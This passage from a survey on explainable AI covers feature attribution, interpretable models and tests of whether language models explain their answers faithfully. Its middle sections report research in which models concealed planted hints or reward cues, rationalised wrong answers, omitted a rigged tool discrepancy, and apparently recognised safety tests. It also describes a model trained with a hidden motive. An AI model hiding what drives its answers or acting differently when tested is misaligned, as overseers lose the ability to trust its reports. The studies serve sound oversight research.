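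Some narrower questions have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. In the debt example, it is 1, 0 and −2 points per £1,000 at the three banks, although the applicant at the third bank could not tell from it that repaying more than £10,000 starts to lower the score again. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where changing ten pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

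Readers who have only the attributions often cannot find the errors, though they sometimes can if they are also able to query the model. Knowing the model's form helps too. If the applicants knew that more debt could never lower a score, they could rule out the third bank and conclude that repaying would not help them. Rudin counts constraints of this kind as part of what makes a model interpretable.

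*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. In the bank example with matching entries for a guarantor and the guarantor's phone number, one model may use the first entry and an equally accurate model may use the second. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes one of the models or leaves the two entries tied, which makes it incomplete. Interpretable models have the same problem, because two equally accurate scoring rules could also use different entries.

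### High stakes and accuracy

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the premise about stakes strongly, warning that a single wrong prediction in either direction may be unacceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out interpretable models as well. Rudin's proposed alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
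- anyone with more than three priors.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, but they have the advantage that a defendant can see why they produced a prediction and dispute it.

Rudin has better arguments about stakes than the one for zero tolerance. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must do so themselves, and many may not know this. A published formula would show them the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. These errors are a reason to prefer a short model, because publishing a long one would not reduce them.

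The evidence that interpretable models are equally accurate varies in strength. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would be interpretable if it were not secret. A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO is a better test. The task was to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped it find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

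Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results. Limited data usually leave many different models with nearly the best accuracy, a group called the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the group, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This makes a good interpretable model likely, not certain, and finding it can be hard. The program that produced the arrest rules searches for the list that minimises

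share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute on the Florida data, but problems of this type can take very long to solve in the worst case, and many organisations lack staff who can set them up.

Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for data with meaningful features, such as criminal records and credit files. Rudin also proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither version settles what to do when no interpretable model performs equally well. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in their 2026 position paper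 that this is the situation for large language models.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scientists often want to use an explanation of a model to learn how the predicted phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of an accurate model cannot establish this, because accuracy tests compare predictions with outcomes and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test compares the steps the model takes to reach a prediction with the process that produces the outcome.

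In one case, researchers studied networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted areas that included the small markers showing which side of the body is which. Swapping these markers between images of infected and uninfected patients changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the heat maps were faithful. But they displayed the markers in the same way as signs of disease, and only someone who knew how radiologists read X-rays could tell the difference. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

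Better data would have exposed that fault, so Oh and Jin also imagine a model that is right about every possible patient. It could still reach its answers by steps that differ from how the disease actually develops. A second model might follow the real steps and give the same answers. Both would pass every accuracy test, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happened to have the second model would believe something true about the disease, but only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief based on the first model.

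A researcher might instead build known causes into the model. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the world, but point out that the knowledge came from the researcher. In their view, explanations can suggest how something might work, but researchers need theory or experiments to establish whether it actually works that way.

The same reasoning applies to interpretable models. The arrest rules show which facts predict arrest, not what leads people to offend. If several interpretable models fit the data equally well but conflict, at most one can be right about the causes.

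### A language model with readable concepts

The largest attempt so far to build an interpretable language model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained at the company Guide Labs. It has eight billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In an ordinary language model, a long series of layers turns the text into a list of numbers, and a final step converts these into a score for each possible next word. Steerling-8B has an extra module before that final step, which splits the numbers into three parts:

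score of a word = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are more than 33,000 labelled topics and styles. To get them, the team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a standard list, and trained a program to label the training text. The unknown concepts, three times as many, are patterns that the model learned without labels. The residual is whatever neither group captures. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position. Because the final step is linear, each concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly.

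The explanation is exact only for this last stage. A user can read that a concept such as "state elections" raised the score of a word, but the layers that determined that the concept was present are as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. After instruction training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions, but the unknown concepts have no labels. A language model rated how well the known concepts' labels matched the words those concepts promote, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training also increased the overlap between known and unknown concepts, so an unlabeled concept may contain part of what a label describes.

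Steerling-8B can also show which words of the prompt mattered, using integrated gradients with a blank token as the baseline. This baseline is better than most because blanks appeared throughout the model's training. But the path from blank to word runs through mixtures of the two, and training included only complete words and complete blanks, though Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar to the model. A third feature finds training text that resembles the output but is not claimed to have caused it.

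Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept module reduces performance by training smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that stays constant with scale. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up under 1% of a much larger model's. However, the matched pairs were all smaller than Steerling-8B, so the reduction for that model is extrapolated. Its prediction error was 2.72, somewhat higher than the 2.61 that the smaller models implied.

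Comparisons with other models cannot isolate how much Steerling-8B's interpretable design lowers its performance, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of benchmarks, and five comparable models had a mean of about 45%. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The residual gives direct evidence of a trade-off. Removing it would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance dropped so much that the team kept the residual.

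The premise about accuracy now has some support for language models, although people can read a much smaller part of such a model than of a short list of rules.

### Foundations, verification or debugging

Most large models have no such module, and two position papers from 2026 give conflicting advice on what researchers should do with them. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose verifying the outputs of black boxes instead of explaining the models to users. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making any claim about how it works inside. Engineers would still study the internals, but for technical purposes.

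Part of Afroogh and colleagues' case repeats Rudin's first premise, because they define a post-hoc explanation of a black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This definition overlooks true statements that cover only part of a model. Verification also has gaps, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Oh and Jin imagine an X-ray model that relies on how patients are positioned, and it would pass every verification check. A certificate of accuracy also would not give a refused applicant the reasons that US law requires.

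Moshkovitz and colleagues want to reform the field instead. Of the explainability papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They ask researchers to state first what an explanation is for and which claims about it could be shown to be false. One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before it had much theory. They reply that deep learning had accuracy scores to show which ideas worked, and explainability has no comparable measure.

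Both papers accept that post-hoc tools can help with debugging, and neither proposes abolishing them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of the 34 researchers and practitioners had used explanations partly to debug models. Across all purposes, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and 32% said moderately. These are the opinions of people who had chosen to work with the methods, not measured improvements.

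Explanations may also be safer in debugging than in a courtroom, because a developer can test an explanation on the model, as the X-ray researchers did by swapping markers. A wrong explanation wastes some of the developer's time, but a defendant may have to live with the consequences of one. Even Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that another X-ray network had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the images, though she objects that the developer then has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

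A more serious limit is that this check only works when the explanation highlights something suspicious, such as a marker the developer can swap to see whether the output changes. An explanation that highlights nothing suspicious doesn't rule out a fault, because a feature with an attribution of zero can still change the output.

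## Whether language models explain their own answers faithfully

Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes one more run and no access to the model's internals. Unlike MYCIN, which printed the rule it was using, a language model writes its explanation the way it writes any other text, by predicting the next word. The explanation may match the process that produced the answer, but this way of generating it doesn't ensure that.

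People use three kinds of text to explain a language model's answers, and each must meet a different requirement to be faithful. One is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation that comes after the answer cannot have affected that answer, so it is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that determined the answer.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Sun studies it separately from explanations in prose. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the text can be part of the process it describes. A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it gives led to the answer and it leaves out nothing decisive.

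A separate program can also translate the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into text. The translation is faithful if it describes those numbers accurately. It may still fail to explain the answer, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use to produce the answer.

### How reasoning can shape an answer and leave out its cause

A model can write a chain of thought before its answer without the answer depending on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting the text off after each sentence and checking what the model would answer. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, its answer was probably fixed before it wrote the last eight. The study calls such text post-hoc reasoning.

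Suppose a bank asks a language model to apply its loan formula. The model writes that the applicant has been employed for a long time, then that the applicant has a guarantor, and then approves the loan. If its reasoning is cut off after the first statement, the model still approves the loan, because long employment is enough. A test that cuts the reasoning short would therefore count the second statement as post-hoc, even if the model had taken both facts into account. Removing features one at a time has the same problem when one feature can substitute for another.

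*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* warns that the result does not settle whether the text is faithful, because post-hoc reasoning can be accurate and reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. For example, a model may benefit from the extra computation of writing more words, whatever the words are, or it may encode in the wording information that a reader cannot see.

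An omission can have the same effect. Suppose the loan file includes a note from the branch manager asking for an approval. The model writes a paragraph about the applicant's long employment, then approves the loan. When a researcher deletes the paragraph, the model rejects the loan, so the paragraph did affect the decision. But the note may be why the model wrote about the employment and not about something like a recent bankruptcy. In that case, every statement in the paragraph would be true and the paragraph would have contributed to the approval, but a reader would not learn that the note had influenced the decision.

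### Planted hints

Researchers can catch omissions by planting a cause for a model's answer and checking whether it appears in the model's explanation. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In April 2025, Anthropic applied it to two models that write long chains of thought, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or made-up metadata that included the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. In one of these, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. In one example, Claude answered D without a hint but switched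 to C when the metadata listed C as the answer, and it never mentioned the metadata in its reasoning.

When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving hints out for brevity. Both models tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

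These results are good evidence that explanations can omit a decisive factor. The researchers changed only the hint, so apart from random variation, the hint must have caused the change of answer. An explanation that argues for the new answer without mentioning the hint has left out that cause.

The 25% figure covers only cases where a planted hint changed Claude's answer, so it does not measure how faithful Claude's reasoning is in general. The test checks only whether the text mentions the hint, and a text that does could still misdescribe everything else. Results from correct hints are also harder to interpret than results from wrong ones, because a model may use a correct hint to notice a mistake and then solve the problem properly. Its reasoning could then be a fair account of most of what happened, even if it omits the hint.

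Anthropic tried to raise the faithfulness rate by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. It hypothesized that a model that needed its reasoning more would also reveal more in it. The rate rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Their reasoning often argued that the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer includes a hint pointing to fish, and the model argues at length that fish is the answer. A reader who believed the argument would be misled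 about both medicine and how the model chose its answer. Training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning text can make it less revealing, because a model can learn to stop mentioning something that it still relies on.

Anthropic notes that its experiments used contrived prompts and multiple-choice questions, and tested models from only two developers. Perhaps most importantly, the models could answer without writing any reasoning. Using a hint takes no working out, so a model can follow one without writing anything about it. On a task too hard to do without written steps, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

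How reassuring this is depends on how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and newer models can work out more. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that readers are less able to catch problems by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than they were with GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results suggest that fewer tasks now force a model to show its reasoning. They come from other tests, so they do not show whether the newer models would mention more or fewer hints than the two from 2025.

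### Contradictory answers to paired questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions with no planted hint. Researchers asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless the two things are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote an argument for each answer. Across the 15 leading models tested, the rate ranged from 0.04% to 13%.

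A model can contradict itself even when its chains of thought are faithful. If asked twice which of two rivers is longer, it might recall the length of one as 1,000 km the first time and 1,200 km the second. It could reason correctly from each figure and still give opposite answers, one of which would be wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* considers random memory errors as an explanation, but argues that several lines of evidence favour another account, in which models are biased by a question's phrasing and then write reasoning that justifies the biased answer. The two accounts can be distinguished in principle, because random errors would push answers in both directions, while a phrasing bias would push them the same way across many questions. The evidence comes only from the models' outputs, since the study did not trace the internal steps that produced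 the answers.

A rate of 0.04% can understate how often a model rationalises, because the test only catches rationalisations that lead to contradictory answers. A model that recalls the right answer and then writes a comparison to support it will answer both questions consistently and pass, even though the comparison didn't affect its answers. A model that knows more facts will therefore do better on this test, even if its reasoning is no more faithful.

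### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests that look for reasoning errors or susceptibility to misleading prompts have less to measure as models improve, because such failures become rarer. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Newer models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, so the hint test is less powerful but still works.

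Their own test looks for something that an explanation should achieve. If a self-explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
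3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The result is a measure called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations raise accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made prediction worse.

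Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions were the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users. Larger Qwen 3 models gave better explanations of their own answers than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

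Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% with GPT-5.2 and 15.1% with the small model Qwen 3 0.6B. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, so that continuing straight would kill the women, it swerved and killed the men.

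Most of the misleading explanations did not follow the pattern of that example, which suggests a hidden bias. When the model predicted a person's income, changing the person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 40% more likely, and changing the occupation made one about 25% more likely. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had difficulty describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

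Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues asked other models that had given the same answers to explain them. The original model's explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers attribute this partly to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that outsiders cannot get. The model could have this knowledge without inspecting what it had just done. The same network produced the answer and the explanation, so both may reflect the same general tendencies, and a description of those tendencies would predict its other answers well.

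A more basic objection is that an explanation can help predict decisions without describing their cause. Applicants at the bank always list both a guarantor and the guarantor's phone number or neither, but only the guarantor entry affects the score. An explanation that gave the phone number as the reason would be false, yet it would predict the decision for every real applicant. Mayne and colleagues choose related cases from real data because artificial changes can produce impossible patients. But features that always occur together in real data can't be tested separately, so only an invented applicant with one entry and not the other would show that the explanation was false.

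Explanations can also help by showing how close a decision was. If a model writes that a case was borderline, a predictor can expect a small change to reverse the answer, even without knowing which feature mattered. The gain is therefore good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they identify what caused any one answer.

### Asking for scores and counterfactuals

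Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked three language models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, for example whether two shopping sites are listing the same camera, and to explain their decisions. The tests covered ten datasets, and the models had to provide counterfactuals as well as attributions for each field or word.

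The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they agreed poorly with evidence about which changes reversed a decision. Established post-hoc methods were significantly more reliable, but Teofili and colleagues say they require a prohibitive amount of computation for large language models.

The two studies are compatible because they asked models for different things. A loose statement such as "long employment outweighed the missed payments" can help a predictor, but a model that can write it may still be unable to give an accurate number for every word of its input. The study of database records also covers one narrow task, while Mayne and colleagues used a wider range of subjects but only yes-or-no questions about short profiles.

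To check a counterfactual, a researcher makes the proposed change and sees whether the model's answer reverses. A program that searches for counterfactuals by running the model on altered records can check them this way before reporting them, while a model writing a self-explanation has to predict the result without checking it. This gives the search program an advantage in the test, but users would benefit from the checking as well.

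Such a guess is easy to check. If a language model tells a refused applicant that a guarantor would have changed the decision, the bank can add a guarantor to the application and run the model again. Teofili and colleagues' program Ellmer similarly uses self-explanations as the starting point for a post-hoc search. They report that its explanations are about as good as those of the post-hoc methods and take as little as a tenth of the computation.

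### Translating internal activity into text

A model writes both its self-explanations and its chains of thought, so either can leave out part of what the model computed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning a model's activations into text.

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model that the researchers want to understand, and they leave it unchanged. The verbaliser receives the target's activation at one position in a text, a long list of numbers, and writes a few paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The researchers train the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to make the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals. They report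 the result as

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

A description can score well without being readable or true. The team therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the target had been reading, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose.

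The descriptions can suggest where odd behaviour comes from. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

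In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how internal features affect the output, supported this. A user who read only the model's reply would have assumed the number came from the tool.

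Anthropic also uses the method to check whether a model represents a safety test as a test even when its text doesn't say so. The researchers sample 50 random positions from a response and count it as showing awareness if the description of any one position refers to being in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in conversations with real users.

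Nobody can directly observe what the model "believed" in these tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. These results support comparisons between conditions but not the percentages themselves, which depend on the choice of 50 positions. In a test about blackmail, the measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

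### Checking the translations

Some claims in a description are easy to check because they concern the text the target was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that more training did not reduce it. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

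Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training goal. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the right activation, but not that the description is true.

In the loan example, suppose one number inside a model is 1 when an applicant has a guarantor and 0 otherwise. A verbaliser writes "long employment" whenever the number is 1 and "short employment" whenever it is 0. The reconstructor learns to turn the first phrase into 1 and the second into 0, so it recovers the number perfectly and the score is 1, even though every description is false.

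Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code between the two programs. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the false description in the loan example would pass the same test, because "long employment" still means long employment in French. Starting from accurate summaries makes such a complete mix-up unlikely, but smaller errors are common and do not reliably lower the score. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But false claims related to the text contributed more than unrelated ones, so a wrong detail can help the reconstruction if it is close to the truth.

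A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the second with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

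Adding a mouse to the description might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much as models follow planted hints without mentioning them. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random adjustment. The edit did not name a number, so the descriptions had apparently captured something that influenced the choice.

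Causal checks like these need a separate experiment for each claim, and other researchers have looked for checks that apply more widely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and based on it. It compares the reconstruction with activations from unrelated texts to show what score would arise by chance. Its definition of faithfulness explicitly excludes whether a description captures what the model goes on to compute, so a description that passed would not necessarily explain the answer.

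Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separately measure how much information a description contains, whether the context supports its claims, and how well it is written. They also point out that rewarding a single best reconstruction can give the same reward to descriptions that convey different things. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, and another fits 0 three times in four and otherwise −2 or +2 with equal chance. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead reward the verbaliser according to the whole range of activations that fit its description. In three families of open models, this kept the gains in information while slowing the growth of made-up claims and bad writing. Fraser-Taliente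 and colleagues had found no growth in false claims, so whether such claims increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count them.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the translation into two steps. One program uses the activation to reconstruct the text the target model was reading. A second program answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a researcher can read that text and see what an answer is based on. Across six kinds of text, the method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the best alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better.

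Most of these measures compare a description with something the researchers can see, usually the model's input text. People who use the descriptions often want to know something else, such as whether the model was planning to deceive its user. A method may describe the input accurately and still report a plan the model did not have, so fewer false statements about the input would not rule out this error.

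The translations can be useful despite these errors. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an AI agent to find it without access to the training data. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations and in under 3% without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. Because the agent still failed in more than four out of five attempts, the translations are a poor basis for declaring a model safe, but they may give useful leads to an investigator who can test them. Anthropic reads the translations for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

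Anthropic has used the translations in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but over the past year had turned more to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

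## Which explanations users prefer

A preference is a choice among explanations, and satisfaction is how content a user feels with one of them. Researchers measure both by asking people to rank several explanations, choose between two, or rate one on a scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system". They distinguish satisfaction from the goodness of an explanation, which researchers who did not build the system judge with a checklist. To measure satisfaction, they wrote questionnaire items about seven attributes from psychological research, including completeness, sufficient detail and usefulness. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the resulting Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has eight items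 with five possible answers each. One item reads, "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works."

A person can agree with that item and be wrong. The loan applicant who sees the Shapley values of 30, 30 and 20 may feel well informed but wrongly conclude that long employment alone would not have won approval. The applicant has never seen the formula, so nothing in the explanation would lead them to rate it lower.

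Ratings of usefulness have a similar weakness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions researchers have asked clinicians, such as whether they agree that "CORONET helps me in making safe clinical decisions on patient management". The answer is an opinion about the safety of decisions made with CORONET, a clinical support tool, and researchers would have to examine the decisions to find out whether they were safer.

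People may not judge each quality of an explanation separately. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. Their ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust correlated with their overall satisfaction. These qualities may make people satisfied, but people who like an explanation overall could also rate it higher on everything else. The completeness ratings are a good reason to suspect this, because nobody can tell what an explanation leaves out without knowing the model.

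A high rating can even be a bad sign. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust and satisfaction only when the system deserves them. For example, a good explanation of a bad credit model should make people trust the model less.

### Why this and not that

Research on how people explain things to each other predicts some of their preferences. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research and drew out four findings that AI researchers had mostly overlooked:

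- People ask for explanations by contrast. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another.
- They expect a few selected causes, and rarely the complete list.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical generalisations.
- They treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

The contrast is often unspoken. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, called the foil, is what the person expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that answering such a question can be easier than listing every cause, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates this with a program that identifies birds. If a user asks why the program did not label a bird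 a magpie, a good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Pointing to the bird's beak, feathers and feet would not help, because magpies have those too.

In the loan model, the selected cause changes with the foil. Take an applicant who has a clean payment record but neither long employment nor a guarantor, and who therefore scores 30 and gets no loan:

| What the applicant asks | A true answer |
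|---|---|
| Why did the bank approve my colleague, who has a clean record and years in the same job, and not me? | You have not been in your job for long. |
| Why did it approve my sister, who has a clean record and a guarantor, and not me? | You have no guarantor. |
| Why did it refuse me when I have never missed a payment? | A clean record adds only 20 points, which is not enough by itself. |
| Why did I score more than my neighbour, whom it also refused? | Your neighbour has missed payments. |

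When a bank writes a letter in advance, it can answer only the question it guesses the applicant has. In a conversation, an applicant who was told only about employment could ask whether anything else would have changed the decision, and learn that a guarantor would have.

The third answer also shows how contrastive explanations differ from counterfactual ones. It corrects the belief that a clean record is enough, without naming anything for the applicant to change. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should come from the user's own reasoning, as it does here. Many programs instead choose the alternative nearest to the model's decision. The paper adds that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are many possible outcomes, as with a choice of treatments, but hard to tell apart when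 there are only two.

Not all philosophers accept that contrast is essential. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that every causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle contrastive explanations even if every one were. The loan model gives this some support. "You need long employment or a guarantor" answers the first three questions in the table, so a bank with such a short rule gains little by tailoring its answers. If a model uses hundreds of features, no short sentence can answer all the questions, and a contrast gives the bank a principled way to leave most of the features out.

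Experiments partly support Miller's account. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions according to stored beliefs and goals. Participants did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, but contrastive explanations led to more trust in the system, and that trust was warranted. Full explanations led to less trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. The paper suggests that some participants may never have considered the foil, the alternative that the program chose for comparison. If so, the result is stronger evidence against having programs guess the foil than against Miller's theory.

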